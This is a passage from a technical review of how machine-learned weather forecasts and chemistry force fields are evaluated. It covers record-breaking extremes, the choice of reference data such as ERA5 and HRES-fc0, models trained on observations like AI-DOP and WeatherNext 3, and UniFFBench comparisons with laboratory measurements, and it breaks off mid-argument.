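Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this by comparing GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything more extreme in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record, so an unusually mild January day could count as a heat record. The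 year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had lower errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had lower errors at nearly all forecast lengths, especially short ones. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. This underestimation grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign of an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

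Two replies appeared in October 2026. Both argue that the design of the test could have produced much of this result.

### A perfect forecast that fails on records

Suppose that, given everything knowable three days ahead, Saturday's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the record is 40 °C. A model trained on squared error should forecast the mean, 38 °C, because no other single number would give a lower average squared error over many such Saturdays.

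Of these Saturdays, 16% break the record, and their average temperature is 41.1 °C, so the best possible forecast is about 3.1 K too low on those days. The shortfall is 3.9 K on days above 41 °C and 4.7 K on days above 42 °C. It grows almost linearly, as in the data of Zhang and colleagues, even though this forecast has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove in general that even an ideal average looks too low when only high outcomes are selected, because the low outcomes that balanced them are discarded.

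Other forecasts for the same Saturdays do better or worse depending on which days count:

| Forecast | Typical error, all days | Typical error, record days | Share of records predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 °C, the true average | 2.0 K | 3.2 K | none |
| 41 °C, an exaggeration | 3.6 K | 0.9 K | all |
| One random draw from the bell curve | 2.8 K | 3.8 K | 16% |

Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma: a test restricted to extreme outcomes rewards people for always predicting extremes.

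HRES is a single simulation, so it is more like the random draw than the average. According to the replies, this makes comparing it with an average unfair, which is true for counts of predicted records. But the random draw has larger errors than the average even on record days, so the difference between a single run and an average can't explain why HRES had lower errors. HRES must also have been biased towards extremes, had information the learned models lacked, or been scored against an easier reference.

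There is evidence that HRES leaned towards extremes when forecasting heat. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which Zhang co-wrote, found that HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred in 2022. HRES missed 47% of the records that occurred, and 65% of those it forecast were false alarms. Aurora missed 73%, but only 29% of its forecast records were false alarms. But HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records.

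Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran two checks. In one, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down in steps and counted hits and false alarms at each setting, so that a model would not score worse merely because its forecasts were cautious. In the other, they kept only cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for daily use had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES performed better in both checks.

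### A score that counts every day

The threshold-weighted score avoids the dilemma by including the days without a record. It needs a forecast that gives probabilities:

$$\int_t^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $t$ is the old record, $y$ is the temperature that occurred, and $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$. The term $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 when $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Without the lower limit $t$, this would be the ordinary CRPS. Lower scores are better.

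The bell curve above scores 1.72 K if Saturday reaches 42 °C. If Saturday stays below the record, the forecast scores 0.01 K, a small penalty for giving a record a 16% chance. The average over all such Saturdays is 0.15 K. A forecaster who moves the bell curve up to 41 °C averages 0.59 K, so exaggerating no longer improves the score.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied this score to single forecasts. They first turned each model's forecasts into probabilities, based on the weather that followed similar forecasts. On forecasts for 2020, with ERA5 as the reference, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast length they tried. A GraphCast forecast can evidently be a useful warning even when it stays below the old record. The comparison measures what a model could achieve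 after correction, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the probabilities to the same forecasts they scored.

The result also depends on the year, the models or the reference. In a similar test for 2022 against ECMWF's operational analysis, HRES did best in short forecasts. It ranked last in longer forecasts on a related score based on squared error, but that score penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size.

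### Heat records in 2022

An ensemble already gives probabilities, so comparing ensembles avoids comparing an average with a single run. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared the 50-member IFS ensemble with two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast). They checked forecasts for land areas in 2022, up to five days ahead, against HRES-fc0, the set of HRES starting states.

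Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on forecast length, were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, all 50 IFS members were too cool even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave the actual temperature a substantial probability.

Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied about as many records as occurred, so it did not miss few records simply by spreading its ensemble members very widely. Records occurred 48% more often than the IFS ensemble implied. WeatherNext 2 also did 24% better on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record fell, 0 if not) and includes all the days without a record.

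Wessel and colleagues corrected much of the physics ensemble's weakness with a simple statistical formula, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, that adjusted the ensemble's average and spread. The share of records that exceeded every member's forecast fell to 9–16%. But the adjusted ensemble predicted too many records, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the original's.

Using HRES-fc0 as the reference could have favoured WeatherNext 2, because its developers had fine-tuned it on that data. Wessel and colleagues therefore repeated the test at 5,778 weather stations, with records taken from each station's history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. The IFS ensemble missed 62–63% of the station records entirely, and the learned ensembles missed 50–52%.

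The learned models do lead, but by less than they appeared to when scored against HRES-fc0. Some of the reduction must come from the usual mismatch between a grid box and a station. Some of the original lead may have come from using HRES-fc0 as the reference.

### Records by depth

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the lead holds when records fall by a large margin. They measured each record's depth, which is its margin divided by the typical year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. If the hottest July temperature in a place typically varies by 1.5 K and the old record is 40 °C, a depth of 2 means 43 °C. They raised the depth threshold $t$ in steps and compared four learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble for 2022, using ERA5 as the main reference.

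Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the IFS ensemble at the old heat record and 55–62% better at a depth of 2. The gain at that depth came mainly from fewer false alarms, so it doesn't show that the learned ensembles predicted the deepest heat well. The IFS ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and some of its false alarms may reflect a difference between ERA5's climate and that of the newer simulator. Also, only 28 of the 5,129 heat records reached that depth, and some may belong to the same heatwave.

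The evidence for cold records is stronger. There were 203 cases at a depth of 2, and all four learned ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble on those cases themselves. WeatherNext 2's average score was 0.38 K, compared with 0.74 K for the IFS ensemble.

The learned ensembles did less well on wind. In two-day forecasts at the old record, three of them scored 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts at a depth of 2, WeatherNext 2 and another learned ensemble, U-Cast, scored about 5% worse than the IFS. Only ArchesWeatherGen scored better than the IFS at every depth and forecast length.

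### The same forecasts with a different winner

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often disagree about whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead of HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost most of their lead, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the IFS in 2020 when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against HRES-fc0.

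Van Velthoven and colleagues then went back to the single forecasts for 2020. They kept the forecasts and the ERA5 records fixed and changed only the reference used to measure the errors. These are typical (root-mean-square) errors two days ahead, in kelvin for temperature and metres per second for wind:

| | Heat, ERA5 | Heat, HRES-fc0 | Cold, ERA5 | Cold, HRES-fc0 | Wind, ERA5 | Wind, HRES-fc0 |
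|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

All three learned models outperform HRES on record heat and cold when the forecasts are scored against ERA5, but underperform it when they are scored against HRES-fc0. On record wind, HRES outperforms all three models with either reference dataset.

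In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, which is common practice. In this table, that would mean comparing GraphCast's error of 1.42 K for heat with HRES's 0.87 K. But 0.87 K is lower than HRES's error over all weather, 0.96 K, and it would be odd if HRES forecast record heat better than ordinary days. More likely, choosing the hottest cases in ERA5 also picks out cases where ERA5 is too hot. HRES-fc0 does not share all of those errors, so many of these days are less extreme in HRES-fc0.

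This does not refute the original finding. Zhang and colleagues also scored the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES still did better on records, even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on HRES-fc0. But Zhang and colleagues did not use ERA5 as the reference for both HRES and the AI models. Van Velthoven and colleagues did so for 1,716 cases where the standard GraphCast and HRES had both forecast a heat record. HRES had the lower error against HRES-fc0 (0.90 K versus 1.09 K), and GraphCast had the lower error against ERA5 (1.07 K versus 1.31 K). The result of the check that selects cases by forecast therefore also depends on the reference.

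We can't tell from the scores which reference is closer to the truth. Over all weather, HRES's error was 1.60 K against ERA5 and 0.96 K against HRES-fc0, so the two references must typically differ by at least 0.64 K, and at least one of them must be off by 0.32 K or more.

Any label that a simulator helped to make can cause this problem, but tests on extremes are especially vulnerable. These tests use the labels both to select cases and to score predictions, so an error in a label can create a test case. If one of ERA5's false warm mornings in Ethiopia exceeded the old maximum, it would count as a heat record, and a model that correctly forecast a normal morning would be scored as having made a large error. Likewise, a chemist who tested a force field on the molecules with the highest DFT energies would include some whose calculations had gone wrong.

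A consistent difference between two simulators can create many such cases at once. Zhang and colleagues found 53,345 wind records for 2020 in ERA5 and 338,235 in HRES-fc0, comparing both with earlier records from ERA5. They suggest that HRES-fc0 may have more because its finer grid can represent stronger local winds.

### What remains disputed

In November 2026, Messori, Lau and colleagues reviewed 73 journal articles for *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and concluded that physics-based models generally still forecast record-breaking weather better than data-driven models. They excluded preprints, including the two replies. Almost all the studies of records they found had tested single forecasts from models trained on squared error. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now running its evaluation on probabilistic models.

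Wind is the best remaining evidence for the original claim. HRES had the lowest errors on observed wind records, regardless of which reference was used to select the cases or measure the errors. Averaging could still explain part of HRES's advantage. FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES forecast more than 4,400 at both ranges. Averaging would cause such a drop because it increases as forecasts get longer, while a fixed cap would not. However, Pangu-Weather's count did not fall, and Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap in short forecasts, where averaging should matter least. Neither reply checked wind records against station observations.

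It is also unclear how well forecasts of local records test extrapolation. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and AIFS forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. The models had probably learned enough from similar storms elsewhere. But a FourCastNet model trained on data without strong tropical cyclones predicted Category 5 storms poorly.

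Each of these tests covers only a year or two, so a few large heatwaves can dominate a region's results. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherGen's lead on heat records almost disappeared in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, but one year of data isn't enough to tell whether this is typical. In Africa, ERA5 and HRES-fc0 place the 2022 heat records in different areas, and there are few stations to show which is right.

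## Training weather models on observations directly

A model trained on ERA5 learns ERA5's version of a record-breaking day, and a model trained on HRES-fc0 may learn a different one. Researchers can avoid choosing between them by using measurements as labels. The main reason to do so, according to the abstract of *WeatherNext 3*, is that a forecast inherits any biases in the analysis. The need is even clearer for other planets. Mars has three reanalyses, and *MarsNet* (2026) concludes that none is an obvious "true" state to train on. Researchers nonetheless trained the first learned models of the Martian atmosphere on gridded records of this kind and scored them against the same records.

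*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) points out that even models that forecast directly from observations are usually trained with reanalyses as labels, so they inherit the reanalyses' biases.

### Predicting the next readings

ECMWF has been trying to forecast the weather without an analysis, in a project called AI-DOP (direct observation prediction). *GraphDOP* (2024) describes an early version. The network takes in 12 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments, and predicts the readings of the next 12 hours.

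1. An encoder turns each reading into numbers and attaches them to the nearest of 40,320 points around the globe, about 111 km apart.
2. A processor, the main part of the network, moves the numbers at these points forward in time.
3. A decoder takes the place and time of a later reading and computes, from the three nearest points, what that instrument should report.

Leaving out some details of the averaging, training minimises

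$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,(z_j-\hat z_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is an actual reading, $\hat z_j$ is the prediction, and the weight $w_j$ balances the different instruments and satellite channels. This looks much like the observation term in the cost function of 4D-Var, ECMWF's data assimilation method. The difference is that 4D-Var computes the expected readings with a simulator and a formula for each instrument, while GraphDOP has to learn both from data. Nobody supplies labels for the numbers at the 40,320 points. They only have to be good enough to predict readings.

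Most of the readings are indirect. An infrared satellite instrument, for example, measures radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which depends on temperature, moisture and cloud together. Where weather balloons go up beneath the satellite, the network can learn which balloon readings go with which satellite readings. It can then predict what a balloon would measure over the Pacific, where few are launched. GraphDOP's developers suggest that this is how the model forecasts a detailed jet stream there.

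### Better near the ground, worse higher up

The developers trained GraphDOP on observations from 2004–2021 and compared it with the IFS, ECMWF's simulator, on readings from the winter of 2022/23. One day ahead, GraphDOP's errors in two-metre temperature at stations were 15% lower than the IFS's. At three to five days, they were lower in the tropics but higher in the Northern Hemisphere. Against AMSU-A, a satellite instrument sensitive to temperature at many heights, the IFS was clearly better on every channel globally, though GraphDOP was better in the tropics on one lower-atmosphere channel. In a GraphDOP forecast of Hurricane Ian, the storm followed roughly the right path but moved much too slowly.

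GraphDOP's 15% lead is less impressive than it sounds because its starting data were about five hours more recent and the IFS forecasts were uncorrected. Earlier work cited in *GraphDOP* found that a statistical correction typically cuts the IFS's errors at stations by 10 to 15%. GraphDOP learned from station readings, so its forecasts already include something like this correction. Its temperature errors were much larger when measured against ERA5 on a grid than at the stations. This is consistent with that explanation, but the errors could also be larger because the grid includes many places with no stations to learn from.

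*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version and compares its forecasts with observations for June 2022. In the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, its two-metre temperature error began at 1.8 K, compared with 2.4 K for the IFS at the same 30 km resolution, and remained lower until day four. Its errors for wind near the ground were lower out to day ten. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was better. Errors were larger in winter, and the team attributes this partly to a lack of observations of things like snow.

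A later version, AIFS-DOP, has also produced a trial reanalysis. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that it covers 1981 to 2022 on a grid of about 112 km and took one working day to generate. Its upper-level winds were about as accurate as ERA5's at the same resolution, but it was too moist in dry regions such as the poles, and its hurricanes were too weak. AIFS-DOP never trained on ERA5, so its weak hurricanes can't have come from that dataset. The coarse grid is the more likely cause, and a coarse grid may also partly explain weak hurricanes in models that did train on ERA5.

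### The real-time prototype

In November 2026, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) announced that AI-DOP was making forecasts every day from live data. Two models run side by side, with grids of about 100 and 30 km. They take in:

- microwave and infrared readings from satellites (AMSU-A, ATMS, MHS, IASI and CrIS)
- winds over the sea from ASCAT, a satellite radar
- radio occultation, which measures how the air bends signals from navigation satellites
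- reports from land stations, ships and buoys
- balloon and aircraft measurements
- atmospheric motion vectors, which are winds estimated by following clouds and moisture from one satellite image to the next.

GraphDOP's single 12-hour window was a handicap because forecasting several days ahead requires information about how the weather has been developing. The prototype therefore steps through the last 30 hours in five six-hour windows. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows of past observations* (2026) describes such steps as warm-up cycles, in which the system estimates the full state and feeds the estimates back in. The model then runs forward without new observations.

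Its output is in what ECMWF calls observation space. A forecast map for AMSU-A shows what the instrument would measure at each grid point, and a temperature map shows what a weather station would report there.

New observations reach the system every ten minutes, and a forecast can follow within minutes, so ECMWF sees no basic obstacle to half-hourly updates. Handling live data is harder, because they arrive with gaps, delays and faults that a carefully prepared training set doesn't have.

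### WeatherNext 3 mixes its labels

Google's WeatherNext 3, from September 2026, is trained on both analysis data and observations. Most of its labels still come from ERA5 (1959–2015) and from HRES starting states and short forecasts (2016 onwards). It is also trained to predict temperature and dew point measured at weather stations, on ships and on buoys; rainfall from two satellite-based records; and the features of tropical cyclones.

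To forecast for a station, the network combines its internal description of the weather at that location with the altitude, whether the place is land or sea, and the exact time, so it can make a forecast for anywhere. To test this, the developers left a random 5% of land stations out of training. At the airport stations in that group, the CRPS for temperature in short forecasts for 2024 was up to 30% lower than that of the previous model, WeatherNext 2, and up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Temperature errors were almost the same at the unseen stations as at those used in training, so the model had not simply memorised each site.

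Some of this gain must come from training on observations instead of the analysis, since WeatherNext 3's own gridded forecasts, which were trained on the analysis, did worse at the same stations. But a grid box would differ from a station even in a perfect analysis, so it is unclear how much. The developers also acknowledge that the station output, which they trained with the rest of the network frozen, is close to the statistical corrections that forecasters have used for decades.

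The station labels also include some values from the analysis. Without them, the model had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. To correct this, the developers added 2,000 "pseudo-stations" an hour at random locations, with values copied from ERA5 or HRES. Errors at the held-out stations did not get worse, but those stations are mostly in well-observed regions, so this result is little evidence of accuracy in the Andes. The pseudo-stations could remove the strong biases there, but not errors in the analysis itself.

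The developers also deleted training readings that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C. That gets rid of broken thermometers. It would also get rid of the 44.0 °C reading on Skyros, which was far above ERA5's value, and extremes that ERA5 misses are among the best reasons to train on stations in the first place. (They did not apply this filter to the test readings.)

Rainfall has two sets of labels, IMERG and PARDIG. IMERG is a NASA product based on microwave and infrared satellite data and adjusted to rain gauges. PARDIG is the output of a separate network, which Google trained to reproduce the rain estimates of a satellite that carries a rain radar. The satellite covers only a narrow strip at a time, and the network fills in everywhere else using other satellite data and fields from ERA5 or HRES. Although PARDIG is a model's output, Google's preliminary tests found it closer to ground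 radar and gauges than IMERG is.

Compared with WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble, the forecasts trained on PARDIG cut the CRPS in the first days by:

| Reference | Largest reduction |
|---|---|
| IMERG | 60% |
| Ground radar in the United States | 30% |
| Rain gauges | 10% |

The 60% gain is the least trustworthy of these results, because IMERG was one of the model's training targets. The gain against gauges is smaller partly because a gauge measures rain at a single spot, while the model predicts it for a whole grid box. Comparing two of WeatherNext 3's outputs gives clearer evidence that the labels matter. The output trained on IMERG scored better than the one trained on PARDIG when IMERG was the reference, worse against US radar, and about equally well against gauges. All of these scores are weak evidence about floods, because the developers' tests went no higher than 4 mm of rain in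 six hours.

### Storm records as labels

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which rivalled the official forecasts in 2025, had already combined two kinds of label. According to *WeatherNext 3*, the model learned from global analyses and from IBTrACS, the archive of storm records. Its developers converted each storm's position, strongest wind and size into values on a grid, and trained the network to predict these alongside the ordinary weather.

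This matters most for intensity, because ERA5's cyclone winds are about 15 m/s too low on average. Suppose a storm's strongest wind is 60 m/s in the records and 45 m/s in ERA5. A model trained only on ERA5 labels should learn to forecast 45. A model with a separate output for the strongest wind, trained on the records, can forecast 45 in its wind field and 60 in that output, without a grid fine enough to resolve the ring of strongest winds. It still learns from the analysis how the surrounding weather steers the storm and supplies it with energy, which the records don't include.

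The model predicted intensity better than the IFS in 2025, but we can't tell how much the storm records contributed, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. The corrections that Gomez and colleagues fitted to storm records are better evidence of the records' effect, because the weather models themselves stayed the same.

Storm records are scarce, however. WeatherNext 3 uses the same approach in a larger network, and its ensemble forecasts of storm intensity were overconfident. Its developers suspect some overfitting to the cyclone data. They had weighted errors in a storm's wind speed 20 times as heavily as errors in upper-air temperature so that the few storm records would influence training alongside millions of grid values.

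### Errors that come with the instruments

A model trained on readings learns the average reading, so it learns an instrument's bias just as an emulator learns a simulator's. A constant bias of known size would do little harm, but *GraphDOP* notes that the systematic errors can change over time and that the set of satellites changes during the training period.

Suppose a sensor reads correctly in its first year and then drifts warm by 0.1 K a year. Its average bias over ten years of training data is 0.45 K, and the model learns this bias. In year eleven the sensor reads 1.0 K too warm. The model's forecast would be 0.45 K warmer than the real atmosphere but 0.55 K colder than the sensor reading, so scoring it against the sensor would give its error the wrong sign.

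4D-Var estimates and corrects each satellite instrument's bias as it runs. The estimates depend partly on the simulator, so the corrections can introduce some of the simulator's bias into the data. GraphDOP's developers prepared their satellite data both with and without these corrections to study the difference.

Training on observations alone also provides no labels for quantities that no instrument reports. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (2024), which first proposed AI-DOP, criticises forecasting centres for going to "extraordinary lengths" to turn observations into gridded fields of unmeasured quantities, but some of those fields are useful. WeatherNext 3 predicts the vertical motion of the air at 13 levels because the analysis provides it, whereas GraphDOP can forecast only the types of observation in its training data.

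Forecasts for places without instruments are possible but hard to check. GraphDOP's upper-level winds agree well with ERA5 even where there are no balloons or aircraft. This agreement is better evidence of accuracy than it would be for GraphCast because GraphDOP, unlike GraphCast, did not learn from ERA5. However, GraphDOP and ERA5 use data from many of the same satellites, so an error in that data could affect both.

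### When a measurement contains a model

ASCAT measures radar echoes from ripples on the sea, and a formula converts the echoes into a wind speed and direction. Such a conversion is called a retrieval, and any error in the formula becomes an error in the label.

Atmospheric motion vectors usually depend on a weather simulator too. Satellite images show how fast a cloud is moving but not directly how high it is. One way to find the height is to measure the temperature of the cloud top and look up where a forecast has air of that temperature. If the air cools by 6.5 K per kilometre of height and the forecast is 3 K too warm, the wind ends up nearly half a kilometre too high. GraphDOP's developers left these winds out for this reason, but ECMWF's real-time prototype includes them. GraphDOP still relied on a simulator in part, because its developers used ERA5 to screen out gross errors in some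 conventional observations.

A reading can still be a measurement after a physical model has processed it. An electronic thermometer measures electrical resistance and uses a formula to convert it to temperature, and people accept the result as a measurement. When testing a forecast, it is more useful to ask whether the processing could give the label the same errors as the forecast.

| Label | Main processing | How a weather simulator can affect it |
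|---|---|---|
| Station temperature | calibration | through filters that compare it with ERA5 |
| Satellite radiation reading | calibration, sometimes a bias correction | through the bias correction |
| Atmospheric motion vector | cloud tracking and a height estimate | through the height |
| PARDIG rainfall | a retrieval, then a neural network | through the network's ERA5 and HRES inputs |
| ERA5 temperature | data assimilation | through the short forecast and the simulator's equations |

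By this test, a label can be good enough for one comparison but not for another. ASCAT's formula may be wrong about very strong winds, but there is no reason to expect a model trained only on balloon data to share that error, so ASCAT winds could still reveal that model's mistakes. A model trained on ASCAT winds would learn the formula's errors, and scoring it against more ASCAT winds would not reveal them.

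## Checking chemistry models against laboratory measurements

No instrument can measure the force on a single atom inside a crystal, so chemists have to test machine-learned force fields indirectly. They simulate a material with the force field, calculate a property that a laboratory can measure, such as density or stiffness, and compare the result with the measured value.

Mannan and colleagues built UniFFBench to check chemistry models against laboratory measurements on a large scale. It contains about 1,500 minerals with experimentally determined structures. Of these, 1,343 were measured at ordinary temperatures and pressures, and 75 under more extreme conditions. Another 50 are disordered, meaning that atoms of different elements share the same kind of position in the crystal or some positions are empty. A separate set of 100 has measured elastic constants, which describe stiffness.

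The team tested six force fields meant to work for nearly any element: CHGNet, M3GNet, MACE, MatterSim, SevenNet and Orb. Some tests also included UMA and MACE-OMAT, which had much larger training sets. All eight learned from DFT labels. For each mineral, the program built a block of at least 100 atoms, let them settle, then simulated their motion for 50 picoseconds at the temperature and pressure of the experiment. The block could change size, so errors in the predicted forces would make the crystal swell or shrink.

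Many simulations failed before finishing. CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85% of the minerals, while Orb and MatterSim completed every run. MACE and SevenNet completed about 95% of runs under extreme conditions and about 75% on the disordered minerals. The failures in CHGNet and M3GNet probably come from the models themselves. When Mannan and colleagues pushed two atoms together, these models' force curves were 100 to 1,000 times rougher than a smooth textbook curve, and DFT forces are not that rough.

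The four stable models' densities typically differed from the measured values by up to about 10%, whereas the acceptable error in practical work is 2 to 3%. Errors were two to three times larger for disordered minerals than for minerals under ordinary conditions. Larger training sets improved stability but did not bring density errors within the practical limit. For minerals under extreme conditions, the error was 5.3% for UMA and 6.9% for MACE-OMAT.

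These accuracy figures exclude every simulation that broke down and every one with an error above 100%, so the figures for CHGNet and M3GNet describe only the few minerals that those models could simulate within that limit. Mannan and colleagues repeated the analysis with limits of up to 500% and reached the same conclusions. Still, the limit excludes overestimates more readily than underestimates, because a prediction for a positive quantity can be more than 100% too low only if it is negative.

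This matters for the elastic constants. $C_{11}$ measures how strongly a crystal resists stretching along one axis, and $C_{44}$ how strongly it resists shear, the kind of deformation that turns a square into a diamond. The average errors against experiment were:

| | $C_{11}$ | $C_{44}$ |
|---|---|---|
| MatterSim | 16.0% | 29.9% |
| MACE | 22.7% | 32.5% |
| SevenNet | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| Orb | 41.5% | 99.8% |

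(The paper's main text gives higher figures for Orb, above 80% for every constant.) An average error of 99.8% under a limit of 100% means that Orb predicted almost no resistance to shear for these crystals, as if they were liquid. The limit kept Orb, although it would have removed a model that predicted more than twice the crystals' actual stiffness.

### Errors from DFT and errors from the model

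Mannan and colleagues compared the measured densities of ten minerals with those from DFT and from the models, which helps to show which of the models' errors came from DFT and which the models added. DFT was off by 2.5% on average, and the four stable models by 5.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the DFT values are for absolute zero and the simulations ran at room temperature. But warming a solid that much usually lowers its density by 1% or less, which is too little to explain the largest errors.

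For niobium, *A general-purpose atomic cluster expansion interatomic potential for niobium* (2026) gives the clearest example of the opposite. The new force field it describes, ACE, matches DFT's value of $C_{44}$ exactly, but DFT puts that value about 30% below experiment. The table combines these results with some from UniFFBench:

| | Measured | DFT | Learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of quartz (g/cm³) | 2.65 | 2.63 | 2.40 to 2.46 |
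| Density of cinnabar (g/cm³) | 8.17 | 7.38 | 6.11 to 7.07 |
| Shear modulus of tungsten (GPa) | 160 | 149 | 37 (SevenNet), 150 (MACE) |
| Shear modulus of corundum (GPa) | 166 | 136 | 6 (Orb), 185 (MACE) |
| $C_{44}$ of niobium (GPa) | 29 | about 20 | 20 (ACE), 5 to 13 (four others) |

Nearly all of the error for quartz comes from the models. For cinnabar, DFT is already almost 10% too low, and the models add to the error. For niobium, ACE's whole error of −9 GPa comes from DFT. The worst of the other four force fields is off by −24 GPa, and about −15 GPa of that comes from the force field itself.

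Most of Orb's error on corundum must come from Orb itself rather than from DFT, because DFT is only 18% too low. The likely reason is that Orb predicts forces directly. Most force fields predict an energy and calculate the forces from its slope, which keeps energy and forces consistent. An elastic constant depends on how fast the forces change as the crystal deforms, and a model that predicts each force separately can get the forces roughly right but this rate of change wrong.

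Tests that compare models only with DFT support this diagnosis but suggest that it is incomplete. In *MOFSimBench* (2025), a benchmark for porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks, Orb predicted a bulk modulus (resistance to squeezing) of 0.07 GPa for one framework, where DFT gives 9.4 GPa. A version of Orb trained only on the older MPtrj dataset predicted 10.9 GPa. Both versions predict forces directly, so the training data must matter too.

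Other models share Orb's weakness on shear. *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) tested a range of models against DFT elastic constants, and all of them had larger relative errors for shear than for stretching. Errors inherited from DFT can't explain this, because DFT was the reference.

Calcite is harder to explain. MACE, SevenNet, MatterSim and UMA all predict a bulk modulus of 150 to 154 GPa, while DFT gives 78 and experiment 69. Mannan and colleagues treat this as a failure to reproduce the training data. But four networks with different designs and training sets would be unlikely to agree to within 3% by chance. A problem common to all four tests, such as a starting structure that differs from the one in the DFT calculation, seems at least as likely.

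Other errors come from mixing PBE and PBE+U labels, which use different energy scales. The force field has to produce one smooth energy curve as an oxygen atom approaches iron, even though its labels switch from one scale to the other. Mannan and colleagues suggest that the model connects the two scales by adding a repulsion that doesn't exist in nature. Each DFT calculation may be reasonable on its own, so checking the labels one at a time would not reveal the problem.

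Lattice parameters, the lengths of the edges of a crystal's repeating unit, often show inherited errors. In *Phase field dislocation dynamics prediction of stacking fault widths in Cu-Al Alloys* (2026), a learned model and DFT both give lattice parameters that differ from experiment, as expected, because PBE is known to overestimate them. *Benchmarking Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Temperature-Dependent Elasticity* (2026) shows that the measured error also depends on which DFT reference is used. For a set of carbides, its models' room-temperature lattice parameters were on average 0.2% above static PBE values. Those static values were 0.4 to 1.2% above the results of DFT simulations that included the atoms' motion at room temperature, so the models' lattice parameters were mostly too large compared with those simulations.

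A model that matches experiment on one property may not match it on another. *Benchmarking of Fast and Interpretable UF Machine Learning Potentials* (2026) reports lattice parameters within 0.2% of experiment for nickel and 0.9% for copper, but thermal expansion 25 to 30% too low for nickel and 15 to 20% too low for copper. The fits included no data on how volume changes with temperature. Magnetism also causes part of nickel's expansion, and a force field without magnetism can't reproduce that part, whatever labels it is trained on. More generally, Mannan and colleagues found that models' scores on a standard DFT benchmark for formation energies correlated poorly with their accuracy against measured densities, lattice parameters and stiffness.

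### Picking the best of many candidates

UniFFBench tests models on existing minerals, but much of the interest in these models is in finding new materials. A search computes the energies of many candidate crystals and keeps those that appear most stable, so it also selects crystals whose stability the simulator overestimates.

Suppose the true stabilities of the candidates have a standard deviation of 100 meV per atom, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 50, average to zero and are unrelated to the true values. If both follow bell curves, the expected true advantage of a candidate with score $s$ over the average $\mu$ is

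$$\mathbb{E}[y-\mu \mid s] = \frac{100^2}{100^2+50^2}\,(s-\mu) = 0.8\,(s-\mu)$$

A candidate that looks 300 meV per atom better than average is therefore really about 240 better. The proportion stays at 80%, but the shortfall grows with the size of the search:

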